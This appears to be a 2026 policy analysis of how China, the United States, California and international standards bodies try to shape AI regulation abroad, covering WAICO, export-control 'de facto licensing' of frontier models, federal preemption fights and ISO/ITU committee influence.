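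The agreement seems to place very few requirements on members' own AI policies. Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) lists its contents as purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision procedures and membership. It calls the organisation a platform for exchange and says joining won't affect governments' cooperation with others or bring "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development. This official account mentions no requirement for members to pass an AI law, test a model, report an incident or accept an inspection. Members will have duties towards the organisation, as in any such body, and they could agree on stricter commitments later.

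The organisation's planned work fits this description. Its priority is to build capacity through training, joint research and technical cooperation. It also plans to match countries that need AI products with countries that supply them, encourage open-source projects, and support the UN. China gains from all of this because it has products to supply.

The members may have different reasons for joining. China's foreign ministry includes "global governance" in the organisation's purpose. Sputnik's summary for Russia lists cooperation under the UN Charter, better access to AI technology, and safe and ethical AI, but doesn't mention governance. A news summary is weak evidence of what a government wants, but a country could easily sign to get the technology and take little interest in the rules.

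China's use of WAICO is a case of forum shopping, since the United States so far has no vote there. Basu expects China to use the organization to build agreement among members and then coordinate their positions at the UN. A bloc of 38 votes would be useful at the UN, but only if its members vote together.

### Rules that travel with equipment

A government can also influence rules abroad by supplying the equipment to which they apply. In 2021 the legal scholars Matthew Erie and Thomas Streinz called this the "Beijing effect" in an article about data governance, with Pakistan as their main case. They attributed the effect to both Chinese supply and local demand, and rejected the simpler explanation that China exports authoritarian government along with its technology. Chinese companies build fibre-optic cables and data centres through the Digital Silk Road, the digital part of China's Belt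 and Road infrastructure programme. Governments of developing countries want that infrastructure, and many also want "data sovereignty", meaning control over data within their borders, which they can model on Chinese law.

In this mechanism, a government adopts a rule because it admires the Chinese one or because its new equipment makes the rule practical. A country with no data centres, for example, can hardly require companies to store citizens' data at home. Once a supplier has built them, the requirement costs much less to enforce. Unlike the Brussels effect, this mechanism doesn't depend on access to a large market.

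Chinese official sources openly treat rules as part of the programme. People's Daily (2026), the Party's newspaper, says the "hard" connections of infrastructure and the "soft" connections of rules and standards are advancing together. It reports that more than three-quarters of the world's countries participate, with over 4,000 projects and more than a trillion dollars of investment. These figures measure how much China has built, but they don't show that any participant changed a law as a result.

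Basu reports that the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei holds critical positions in the AI infrastructure of several countries in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America, and that Chinese products are often cheaper and easier to deploy than Western ones. Countries as different as Iran, Russia, India and Indonesia now shut down the internet or block content, but Basu attributes this mainly to domestic politics. India supports that judgement, since it blocks content even though it has banned many Chinese apps. If Chinese suppliers left hidden access in their equipment, as alleged, that creates a risk of espionage, but a country can be spied on without changing its laws.

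A fair test would compare countries that bought Chinese infrastructure with similar countries that bought from other suppliers, and check whether their data laws diverged after the purchase. Researchers would still have to rule out reverse causation, since a government that already wants to control data may prefer a Chinese supplier.

AI models could spread Chinese rules more directly than cables do. Chinese law requires public chatbots to avoid politically forbidden content, and Basu warns that a Chinese model might censor topics such as the right to protest wherever people use it. The model would then apply Chinese speech rules in countries that never adopted them. Users can sometimes remove the censorship, because many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which lets others retrain them. In 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that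 it had retrained for this purpose. A ministry with few engineers is more likely to use the model without retraining it.

China could also spread a safety rule abroad through open-weight models. If it required developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing its weights, everyone who downloaded the model would benefit, because the developer releases the same version worldwide. China's current rules mostly cover services and content, so they don't have this effect.

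### How much of this concerns frontier risk

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 deals more fully with the gravest AI risks than any other Chinese text, but it is guidance and not legally binding. Chinese cybersecurity bodies published it in September 2025, a year after the first version. It covers the risks that people lose control of AI systems and that models spread knowledge useful for nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and it makes preventing loss of control one of its principles.

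The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities for 2026 to 2030, carries more political weight but has less on these risks. It is the first five-year plan with substantial passages on AI safety. According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, it promotes risk management over an AI system's whole life, including monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and strengthens algorithm registration and security assessments. It also commits the country to "exploring pathways towards AGI development". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most tasks. The only risks the plan gives as examples are "data abuse, deepfakes, and privacy breaches". It may be sensible to leave particular dangers out of a plan that has to last five years, but local officials who read it for priorities will not find biological weapons mentioned.

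Several Chinese officials have spoken about losing control of AI. In March 2026 the minister of industry, Li Lecheng, said that AI must "remain under the control of people". Qi Xiangdong, a delegate to China's main political advisory body, warned that systems with "superhuman" abilities could escape human control. Miao Wei, a former industry minister, proposed an emergency mechanism for AI across government departments, with regular drills. Xi raised human control again in his speech opening the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, the day after the WAICO signing.

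In these texts, Chinese leaders and advisers generally discuss extreme risks in speeches and guidance, while the rules that carry penalties deal mainly with content, labels, data and fraud.

### Concern or positioning

People who think China's concern about AI safety is sincere can point out that Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, in 2018 that AI had to be "safe, reliable and controllable", years before China had a safety message to promote abroad. The Five-Year Plan is written for Chinese officials, who gain nothing from feigning concern in it. China has also placed burdens on its own companies to control risks its regulators take seriously, such as politically sensitive content.

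The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Qiao-Franco and van Beek explain that it includes national security as well as the proper working of a technology. A promise of *anquan* in a Chinese document may therefore mean protection from a rogue system, foreign interference or dissent. Some of the speakers also have other interests. Qi, for example, chairs a cybersecurity company and called for using AI in cyber defence.

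The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (2026), a commentary published by an Australian defence think tank, argues that China's AI diplomacy is largely self-serving. It quotes Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, who thinks China wants openness because it still needs foreign chips, talent, research and models. In his July speech, Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept", which the commentary takes as an attack on American limits on technology exports. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, and cooperation centres with regional blocs such as the African Union. All of this would make sense even if China's government did not care about frontier risk.

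China's speeches about AI safety would make sense whether or not its government cared about the dangers, so they can't settle the question. A willingness to accept drawbacks at home would be better evidence. A worried government would eventually make its own leading developers test for the dangers its guidance describes, even if the tests slowed them down, while one interested mainly in its image would leave the dangers in guidance. China's practice so far is closer to that of a government interested mainly in its image, at least for frontier risk.

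That also has an innocent explanation. China's leaders may worry about loss of control but see no urgent need to bind their developers, because they believe the American ones are ahead. Trigger-based regulation may also help explain the lack of binding rules, since regulators wait for a visible problem before acting. This works tolerably well for deepfakes, where early cases do limited damage and teach regulators what to do, but badly for loss of control or engineered pathogens, where the first visible case could be a disaster.

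### Who has followed

Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries used Chinese AI products and joined China's seminars but had not backed the institutions it was proposing. The July signing of the WAICO agreement made that judgement out of date. Basu's broader point, that developing countries have not adopted the Chinese model wholesale, has held up better. Kazakhstan, Vietnam and Brazil all signed the agreement but kept the European wording in their laws or bills. For these governments, joining a Chinese-led organisation and using European legal wording meet different needs.

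China's earlier treaty proposals also suggest caution about its reach. In 2008 China and Russia proposed a treaty against weapons in outer space, which they revised in 2014. The Strategist notes that few states took it up, and that even some that wanted binding rules did not. WAICO has attracted members faster, probably because it requires less of them, so its membership is poor evidence of how many states would accept a burdensome Chinese rule.

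WAICO's reach is even narrower for frontier models. China is the only signatory named here with a frontier developer, so even a strict WAICO rule on testing would bind mainly Chinese companies, which Beijing can already regulate on its own. A testing requirement in the comprehensive law that the State Council has promised could therefore do more for frontier safety than anything WAICO's 38 members are likely to agree on.

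## How does the United States try to shape AI rules abroad?

China's domestic rules matter for frontier safety because Chinese developers have to obey them, and by the same reasoning American rules should matter most. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) cites a count of 12 developers whose models have probably crossed the EU's compute threshold, seven of them American and one European. But the United States has no AI statute that other countries could copy. It has tried to spread American technology instead, and when US officials became worried about that technology in 2026, they controlled the developers through executive orders, export law and private requests.

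### Exporting technology in place of rules

The White House published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's guide, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the plan's clear message is that regulation must not stifle innovation. One of the plan's three parts concerns diplomacy. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House adopted the Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, the government would help export American AI to allies, counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies, and tighten export controls on advanced chips, partly by verifying their location.

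President Trump signed a separate order on AI exports the same day, ExecutiveGov reported. Under the resulting American AI Exports Program, groups of companies propose packages for particular countries, and the government helps finance the ones it selects. A package covers the AI "stack", from chips and data centres to models and applications.

Supporters of the strategy argue that many governments want AI soon and will buy it from China if they can't buy it from America. Once a country's hospitals and ministries run on one supplier's chips and models, changing supplier is expensive, so the country has a reason to adopt the standards built into the equipment. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said the administration's plans would help "ensure America sets the technological gold standard worldwide", according to ABS-CBN's *Trump admin unveils AI strategy to maintain US dominance*. At the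 New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack" (quoted by Basu). On this view, regulation mainly slows the supplier down. Vice President JD Vance had told an earlier summit in Paris that worries about safety hindered winning the AI race.

The same people object to foreign rules because American companies pay for them. Nagrath, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that American firms will bear "a disproportionate share of the Act's compliance costs". Fines could add to the burden because the EU calculates the maximum from a company's worldwide turnover. Microsoft's turnover in its 2025 financial year was $281.7 billion, so the Act's highest ceiling of 7 percent would come to $19.7 billion, more than the roughly $13 billion that AI contributed.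 Chinese chatbots have 0.03 percent of European chatbot traffic, and Nagrath concludes that Chinese companies can put what they save on compliance into research and winning customers in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia.

The charge is right that American companies pay the most, but that is because they sell most of the AI that Europeans use. Their chatbots get more than 95 percent of chatbot traffic in Europe. A Chinese company with the same sales would have the same duties. The 7 percent ceiling on fines applies only to banned practices such as social scoring. For general-purpose models the ceiling is 3 percent, or about $8.5 billion for Microsoft, which is still a large sum for a mistake in one line of business.

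These market shares also raise doubts about the export strategy. Europe relies heavily on American AI but still wrote the AI Act, which suggests that countries don't adopt American rules just because they adopt American technology. That reliance seems to have given European governments a reason to regulate American companies.

Exported American models carry some rules, though the federal government did not write them. When a ministry in Africa buys access to an OpenAI model, it is buying from a developer whose safety documents follow the EU's Code of Practice and Californian law. As more of the world uses American AI technology, European and Californian requirements may spread further.

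The United States also aims to counter China in international bodies, but its diplomats need to be in those bodies to do so. Basu criticises the Action Plan for opposing Chinese influence there without offering an agenda of its own. The State Department has cut its staff and budget for cyber diplomacy, and at the start of 2026 the administration left the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights online, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build technical skills. A defender of the strategy could reply that little of importance happens in such bodies. WAICO, China's new organisation, requires so little of its members that the United States has lost little by staying out. This argument weakens if any of these bodies starts to write rules with real force, because the United States will have no vote on them.

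### What Washington asks of its own developers

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change in the administration's view of frontier risk to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. Until then, officials had spent months dismissing national security worries about AI and had dealt with the subject mainly by trying to override state safety laws.

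On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The text, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), still credits American leadership to a refusal to overregulate. But it also sets up a procedure for models before their release:

- Security agencies build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
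- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, decides how well a model must perform to count as a "covered frontier model".
- A developer may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
- The developer and the government choose those early partners together.

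Everything the developer does here is voluntary, and Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in the order resemble those in President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump rescinded on 20 January 2025.

The American procedure is almost impossible for another government to copy because its threshold comes from a classified test, whereas the EU's is a public number that any legislator can put in a bill. The American threshold also concerns only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, writes that officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework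 in early August but declined to publish it.

### How an export control works as a licence

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5.

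US export law requires companies to get a government licence before sending certain goods or technology abroad. It also counts the release of controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export. The Commerce Department can tell a single company that a particular product now requires a licence without first writing a general rule, as it did in April 2025 with Nvidia's H20 chip.

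An export restriction on chips affects only foreign sales. But a developer sells access to a model over the internet and usually doesn't know its customers' citizenship. If it may not serve foreigners, the safest course is to serve nobody until the government agrees. This is probably why a ban on foreign users cut Americans off from the model too. The company then needs official permission to sell its product at home, so the ban acts as a licensing requirement.

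Section 3(c) of the June order doesn't prevent this. It limits only what Section 3 authorises, and Section 5 preserves any power a statute already gives a department. Trump could therefore truthfully say that the order created no licensing requirement while the Commerce Department imposed something close to one under export law.

After that, the government got what it wanted without a formal control. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the federal government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). When Trump signed the order, a commentator in Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had predicted that it would become an involuntary approval regime, and he or she saw the two cases as confirmation.

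What developers face can fairly be called licensing, but outsiders can see no published criteria, application procedure or way to appeal, all of which a proper licensing system would have. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it "an arbitrary, post-hoc system" and suggests that the real cause may have been the administration's long quarrel with Anthropic over limits on military uses of Claude. The treatment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 counts against that explanation, because the quarrel was with Anthropic. Worry about cyber-attacks explains both cases, although the quarrel may have made officials harsher with Anthropic. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the order continues the administration's habit of governing through broad discretion instead of ordinary rulemaking. If so, developers should expect more cases like these.

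In October the White House announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*. By early December the White House had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Congress has passed no law requiring such audits.

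### What this means for countries that rely on American models

Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days. Fable 5 was new, so few foreign organisations can have built much on it, but they all learned that an American official could remove a model from their systems overnight without having to explain why. The first customers for GPT-5.6 were American companies, so foreigners had to wait for that model too.

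The episode undercuts the export strategy. Krishnan wants the world to build on American AI from the chips upwards, but a government that does so now has to consider what happens if Washington switches part of it off. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy's analysis for the Indian newsletter Technopolitik, discusses the order as a problem of access and of AI sovereignty, roughly a state's control over the AI it depends on. Stratfor warns that the new limits could help Chinese rivals win foreign sales. Nobody can take back an open-weight Chinese model that a customer has already downloaded, and for a cautious ministry that may outweigh a gap of some months in capability.

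The same episode shows a kind of influence that the EU lacks. The EU affects foreign companies by controlling access to its market, and a company can respond by not selling there. The US government has power over the developers themselves, so when it holds back a model, it does so in every market at once. Siegmann and Anderljung's doubts about a "Washington effect" have held up for legislation. In practice, though, the administration has decided whether and to whom a finished model may be released, while the AI Act does not require approval before release.

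Control over sellers gives the United States influence abroad only as long as foreign customers want what they sell. Each use of that control gives customers a reason to find another supplier, so it should work best when used rarely and against an obvious danger. Foreign governments would accept it more easily if they knew what counted as a danger, but the benchmark for that is classified.

The United States can also delay a model's release, which makes foreign rules irrelevant for a time without persuading anyone to change them. Europeans then don't get the model even if their own law permits it, and the European Commission has nothing to inspect. If Washington allows a quick release, the Commission's rules apply as before.

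### How California's law became the American reference

The federal executive's rules are hard to copy, but the state laws are public and short. California's SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that legislators in several states then emphasized transparency more and liability less. By July 2025, California, New York and Michigan all had bills that would require large developers to publish how they assess and reduce risks and secure their models.

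California's and New York's early bills were similar, but both responded to the same veto, so the resemblance doesn't show that one state copied the other. New York's legislature passed its bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. New York did copy California later, when Governor Kathy Hochul agreed in December 2025 to sign the RAISE Act on condition that legislators bring it closer to the Californian law. Illinois enacted a similar law in July 2026 and went further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Legislators in Illinois could add this costly duty because the rest of the text was already settled. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a wider consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks, even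 as the federal government opposes the states' efforts.

One US state can bind companies worldwide. Several of the leading developers have their headquarters in California, and the rest want to do business there. A state may also set conditions for sales within its borders even when the producers are elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from farms that confine pigs too tightly, although nearly all of the farms were in other states.

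A safety framework covers a model, and a developer trains one model for customers everywhere, so applying one framework everywhere would cost less than making a separate version for California. The same is true of European testing duties. The developer publishes the framework on its website, where regulators in any country can read it.

California's influence abroad has limits. A foreign user harmed because a company broke its framework can ask California's attorney general to act but has no say in the decision. The US Constitution also bars states from making treaties, so California can't trade recognition of its law for recognition of the EU's. Its influence depends on companies and on others copying its law, and it is hard to separate from Europe's when a developer such as OpenAI addresses both sets of rules in one document.

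### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can override state laws through preemption. Opponents of state AI laws argue that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down. Since 2025 they have repeatedly tried to get Congress to override these laws, and they have had to offer more in exchange with each serious attempt.

In 2025 Republicans proposed a moratorium on state AI regulation in a budget bill and offered almost nothing in return. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts how Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed to a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz, then abandoned it within a day. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Without legislation from Congress, the White House continued to oppose state AI laws. CSIS traces this opposition through the Action Plan, an executive order in December 2025 and recommendations to Congress in March 2026.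 The December order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and California's SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the Great American AI Act in draft. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper wrote in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the override could displace all three state laws on frontier developers. In return, the draft would have made the states' main requirements national. The *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office lists transparency, auditing and whistleblower protection among the duties the draft would "elevate" from state law.

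The draft also took its definitions from the states. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared it with SB 53 and the RAISE Act and found a few notable differences, such as a rule that only companies with more than $50 million in revenue count as frontier developers. The draft would therefore have made California's law federal in most respects. It would also have barred states from going further for three years, a long time in this field. Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed but judged it harmful overall because of its sweeping override of state law.

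Trahan also presented the draft as foreign policy, saying it would let the United States "set the global standard on AI" (Roll Call). A federal statute could more plausibly do that than three state laws, because a foreign government looking for an American model would find one text, and American diplomats could promote it. They can hardly recommend the state laws abroad while the White House is trying to get rid of them.

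In September, the federal safety rules offered in exchange for overriding state AI laws became stronger again. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would override state laws, give AI companies a duty of care and let Washington block unsafe models. A month later, Hashim and Irwin described the bill that Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were reportedly negotiating, probably the same one, as a long way from a deal. By December, the main proposals included the power to block models but would not override stronger state laws. With Democrats due to take control of Congress in January, the states' position looks safer than at any time since the fight began.

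### What the bills in Congress would mean abroad

Three proposals for frontier AI were pending in Congress in early December 2026. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. All three would give foreign regulators an American counterpart backed by statute, which they now lack. The proposals differ in how much they would let the United States shape rules elsewhere.

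| Proposal | Main instrument | Likely influence on foreign rules |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification bodies, no binding federal safety standards | A model for how to check developers, with little on what to require |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Conditions that American models must meet in every market |
| SAFE AI Act | Government testers inside companies, safety standards, limits on the pace of development | Control over work that importing countries can't reach |

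Trahan's FRONTIER Act revises a bill that she and Obernolte introduced in July 2026 (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Other governments could copy the bill's use of independent verification organisations or accept those organisations' reports. But the bill sets no binding safety standards, so it would do little to settle how safe a model has to be.

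Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would turn the administration's present practice into law. The US government would keep its power over sellers, so a model that failed to get American approval would presumably be unavailable in Europe and India too. Foreigners would still depend on an American decision, but their main gain would be predictability, since the law would specify who makes the decision and on what grounds. Some governments may want a similar power, though it is of little use to a country with no frontier developer of its own.

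The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft whose backers include one Republican, would go furthest. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before it released them. A federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight. Importing countries have little power over how companies develop models or use them internally, because their authority mostly begins when a company puts something on their market. A model that became dangerous inside an American laboratory could harm people everywhere, and only the American government would be well placed to prevent that.

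This changes the strictness game described earlier. The EU's payoff from being strict alone (*g*) depends on foreign companies wanting European customers, while the US payoff comes from direct authority over most of the leading developers. Strict American rules would therefore protect Americans substantially even if no other country adopted similar ones. But a limit on the pace of development would let Chinese developers catch up, which lowers the payoff. The SAFE AI Act might therefore have its greatest influence abroad as something the United States could offer China in return for similar limits.

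That would require China to believe the limits were coming. Under the draft, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would take effect 18 months after passage, which would be July 2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027.

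## How much influence do states gain through technical standards bodies?

The United States can affect AI abroad because most leading developers have to obey its government. A state without such companies can still help write the technical standards that engineers follow. Legislators usually set a goal, such as adequate risk management, and leave experts to define what is adequate. Whoever writes that definition can influence rules in many countries without persuading any of their parliaments. Since the 5G disputes of the 2010s, Western officials have worried that China is taking over the bodies that write these standards.

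### How a standard gains legal force

ISO and the IEC write their AI standards in a joint subcommittee, JTC 1/SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, one per country, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and the Standardization Administration of China.

1. A national body proposes it. The project goes ahead if two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it, and if at least four or five of them promise experts.
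2. A working group drafts the text. Most of its experts work for companies or research institutes.
3. The national bodies vote on the draft, with one vote each. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
4. ISO and the IEC publish the standard. Nobody has to follow it.
5. A government gives it legal effect, for example by citing it in a regulation or requiring it from suppliers.

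These voting rules make it much easier to stop a standard than to pass one. If 36 participating countries vote and none abstains, ten can defeat a draft, while passing it takes 27.

The EU has a formal procedure for giving technical standards legal effect. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the text, and Commission officials attend its meetings but do not draft. National standards bodies then comment and vote, with more populous countries' votes counting for more. After publication, the Commission checks the standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. An authority that doubts the compliance of a company following the standard then bears the burden of proof. Companies may also ignore the standard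 and rely on their own reading of the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*.

The Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO, and the similar Frankfurt Agreement between CENELEC and the IEC, allow European bodies to adopt an international standard in full or develop one jointly, with both memberships voting on the same text. A proposal from China or the United States can therefore become a European standard. For the AI Act, however, JTC 21 turned down joint work with ISO and the IEC on two important standards, on risk management and trustworthiness. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) gives the reason as "the specificities of the European context". The Commission also asked for a separate European standard on quality management, because it decided that the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001, the management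 standard for which Anthropic holds a certificate, differ from those in the Act.

Under Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, however, members must use international standards in their regulations, unless these would be "an ineffective or inappropriate means" of achieving a legitimate objective. Claussen (2026) explains in *International Regulatory Geopolitics* that a government that departs from international standards must notify the other members. A state that shapes an ISO text can thus influence the regulations of countries that had no part in writing it. The Commission's reason for passing over ISO/IEC 42001 is the kind the Article 2.4 exception allows. The agreement covers goods but not services, so it applies to AI inside a medical device but probably not to a chatbot used over the internet.

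| Body | Who decides | What gives its texts legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | National standards bodies, one vote each | Governments cite or adopt them, and the WTO rule encourages this |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Member governments; companies may submit proposals | Governments cite or adopt them |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | European national standards bodies, including some outside the EU | The Commission cites them in the Official Journal |
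| China's TC260 | Chinese officials, researchers and companies | Chinese regulators rely on them when they apply binding measures |

TC260 is a national committee for cybersecurity standards, so foreign governments have no vote in it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* lists it among the Chinese counterparts of Western AI safety institutes. In 2024, TC260 published security requirements that help companies prepare for the assessment under China's generative AI measures. A different Chinese committee, SAC/TC28/SC42, mirrors the ISO/IEC subcommittee. SESEC, a European project that keeps a standards expert in China, reports in *Participation Statistics of Foreign Invested Enterprises in China’s National Standardization Committees* that foreign-owned companies had members on 61.4 percent of all Chinese technical committees at the end of 2023 but held only 6.0 percent of the seats.

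### Is China capturing the committees?

The argument that China is capturing international standards bodies rests mostly on how fast its presence in them has grown. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), from the United States Studies Centre in Australia, reports that China held 21 leadership posts in ISO in 1998 and 373 in 2023. These posts are secretariats, which run committees, and convenorships, which lead working groups. China also takes part in more ISO committees than any other country. Clingendael, a Dutch think tank, writes that China has increased its proposals to ISO and the IEC by 20 percent a year since 2020, and that central and regional authorities reportedly pay companies to lead standards projects.

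The same figures are less alarming as shares. In 2023, the mostly rich members of the OECD held 84 percent of the ISO posts and other countries besides China held about 4.5 percent, which leaves China with about 11.5 percent. In March 2025, China ran 90 ISO committee secretariats, the United States 92 and Germany 134. In the IEC, China came sixth in 2024 with 15 secretariats, while Germany had 38. The Australian centre also compared posts with patents and scientific articles, and found that China had fewer posts than its output would predict and European countries had more, although Chinese subsidies may have inflated the patent count.

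These totals cover all subjects, so SC 42's own record is better evidence about AI. ANSI runs its secretariat, and the current chair serves until the end of 2027, according to ISO. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) records that China has more than 100 registered experts and convenes two of the five working groups, those on data and on computational approaches. Chinese experts had led six published documents by December 2025. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42* lists 45 in total, so Chinese experts led about 13 percent, close to China's share of ISO posts generally.

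Only two of the six are full international standards, one on data quality and the other on the architecture of knowledge engineering. Two are technical reports, which describe a field and set no requirements. The other two are technical specifications, a provisional type of standard, and one of them covers how people can keep control of automated AI systems. Chinese experts are also leading work on guidance for the risks of generative AI. Most of this work is routine engineering, but human control and generative AI risks both matter for safety.

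China's limited use of these documents at home also weakens the idea of capture. By mid-2025 its mirror committee had adopted only two SC 42 standards, on terminology and management systems, according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting* (2025). Experts from Alibaba Cloud who contribute to the international guidance on generative AI are also drafting a Chinese standard on the subject. They borrowed the international framework but expect to change too much of the technical content for the result to count as an adoption. Many of their colleagues wanted to publish the Chinese version first, to gain an early advantage. The EU has likewise written its own quality management standard. An international standard is less valuable to its main sponsors if they replace it at home, though it may still guide countries that write none of their own.

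Chinese companies also have a commercial reason to take part. Huawei reported on SC 42 and Alibaba on internet standards at a Chinese meeting in 2026, where participants concluded that standards had become critical for market access and compliance abroad (SESEC, 2026). A company that wants foreign customers gains from shaping the tests its products will face, whatever its government wants.

Reports of bloc voting are harder to assess because voting records are not public. Clingendael describes a "bandwagon" strategy in which China sometimes persuades others to vote with it. Members may not officially align their votes, but European and other practitioners say it happens. By September 2019, China had signed 90 agreements on standards with 52 countries and regions, and Clingendael expects these agreements to bring it votes. Under the voting rules, a bloc of ten votes out of 36 couldn't pass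 a Chinese text but could stop a Western one, and the only public sign might be that the standard is never published.

The US Congress ordered a study of Chinese influence in 2021, and CIRA, an American think tank that works for the US government, produced *A New “Great Game?”* (2022). According to the Australian centre's summary, American companies thought the rules of ISO and the IEC were robust, and participants with Chinese state backing had gained very little effective influence, although they attended more meetings and submitted more proposals. American companies had an incentive to complain about Chinese competitors, so their lack of concern is fairly strong evidence for the years up to 2022, but it can't show what has happened since.

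The ITU, a United Nations agency, is the exception. Chinese companies' share of annual contributions to its telecommunications standards rose from 4 percent in 2002 to 55 percent in 2021, and a Chinese official, Houlin Zhao, led the agency from 2015 to 2022. According to the congressional study, participants said that "low-quality proposals" were flooding committees and that the ITU lacked strict procedures. Some private-sector members might leave as a result. But the ITU mostly gives technologies official approval, while the main mobile phone standards come from an industry partnership called 3GPP. China has had the most success in the forum where other countries' companies have the least at stake, though governments in developing countries may still take ITU approval seriously.

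These patterns only partly fit the theories of bargaining over standards. Büthe and Mattli's account would favour China over Europe, because China has about 870 mirror committees to prepare a single position, while Europe's national bodies often vote differently from one another. European countries nevertheless hold far more posts, probably because they started decades earlier. US leadership posts in ISO have fallen since about 2015, while American companies led in AI, which counts against extending Krasner's account to these bodies. But posts are an imperfect measure of national power, since one American company with offices in several countries can pay for experts in several delegations.

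### What African governments chose

Counting posts shows who is present in the committees. To find out which standards governments then use, Lucian Cernat and Hannah Preuss (2026) collected African countries' notifications to the WTO about their rules for telecoms equipment and construction materials. Claussen's review reports the results.

| Standards in African notifications | Telecoms equipment | Construction materials |
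|---|---|---|
| Most common | Variations on international standards, more than half | African standards, 42 percent |
| Second | African standards, 34 percent | European standards, 26 percent |

Cernat and Preuss conclude that the EU has more influence than China in these sectors. This is notable for telecoms, where Chinese companies such as Huawei have built much of Africa's infrastructure. International and African standards account for more than 84 percent of the telecoms notifications, which leaves less than 16 percent for Chinese, European and all other standards. The evidence of EU influence is clearest in construction, but even there African governments preferred African standards.

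The method has two weaknesses. Governments must notify the WTO when they depart from international standards, so the data may omit countries that adopt them and probably exaggerate local variation. The label "international" also doesn't show who wrote a standard. Claussen raises this problem about the United States, which hardly appears in the data but may exert its influence inside the international bodies. The problem applies at least as much to China, given its share of ITU proposals.

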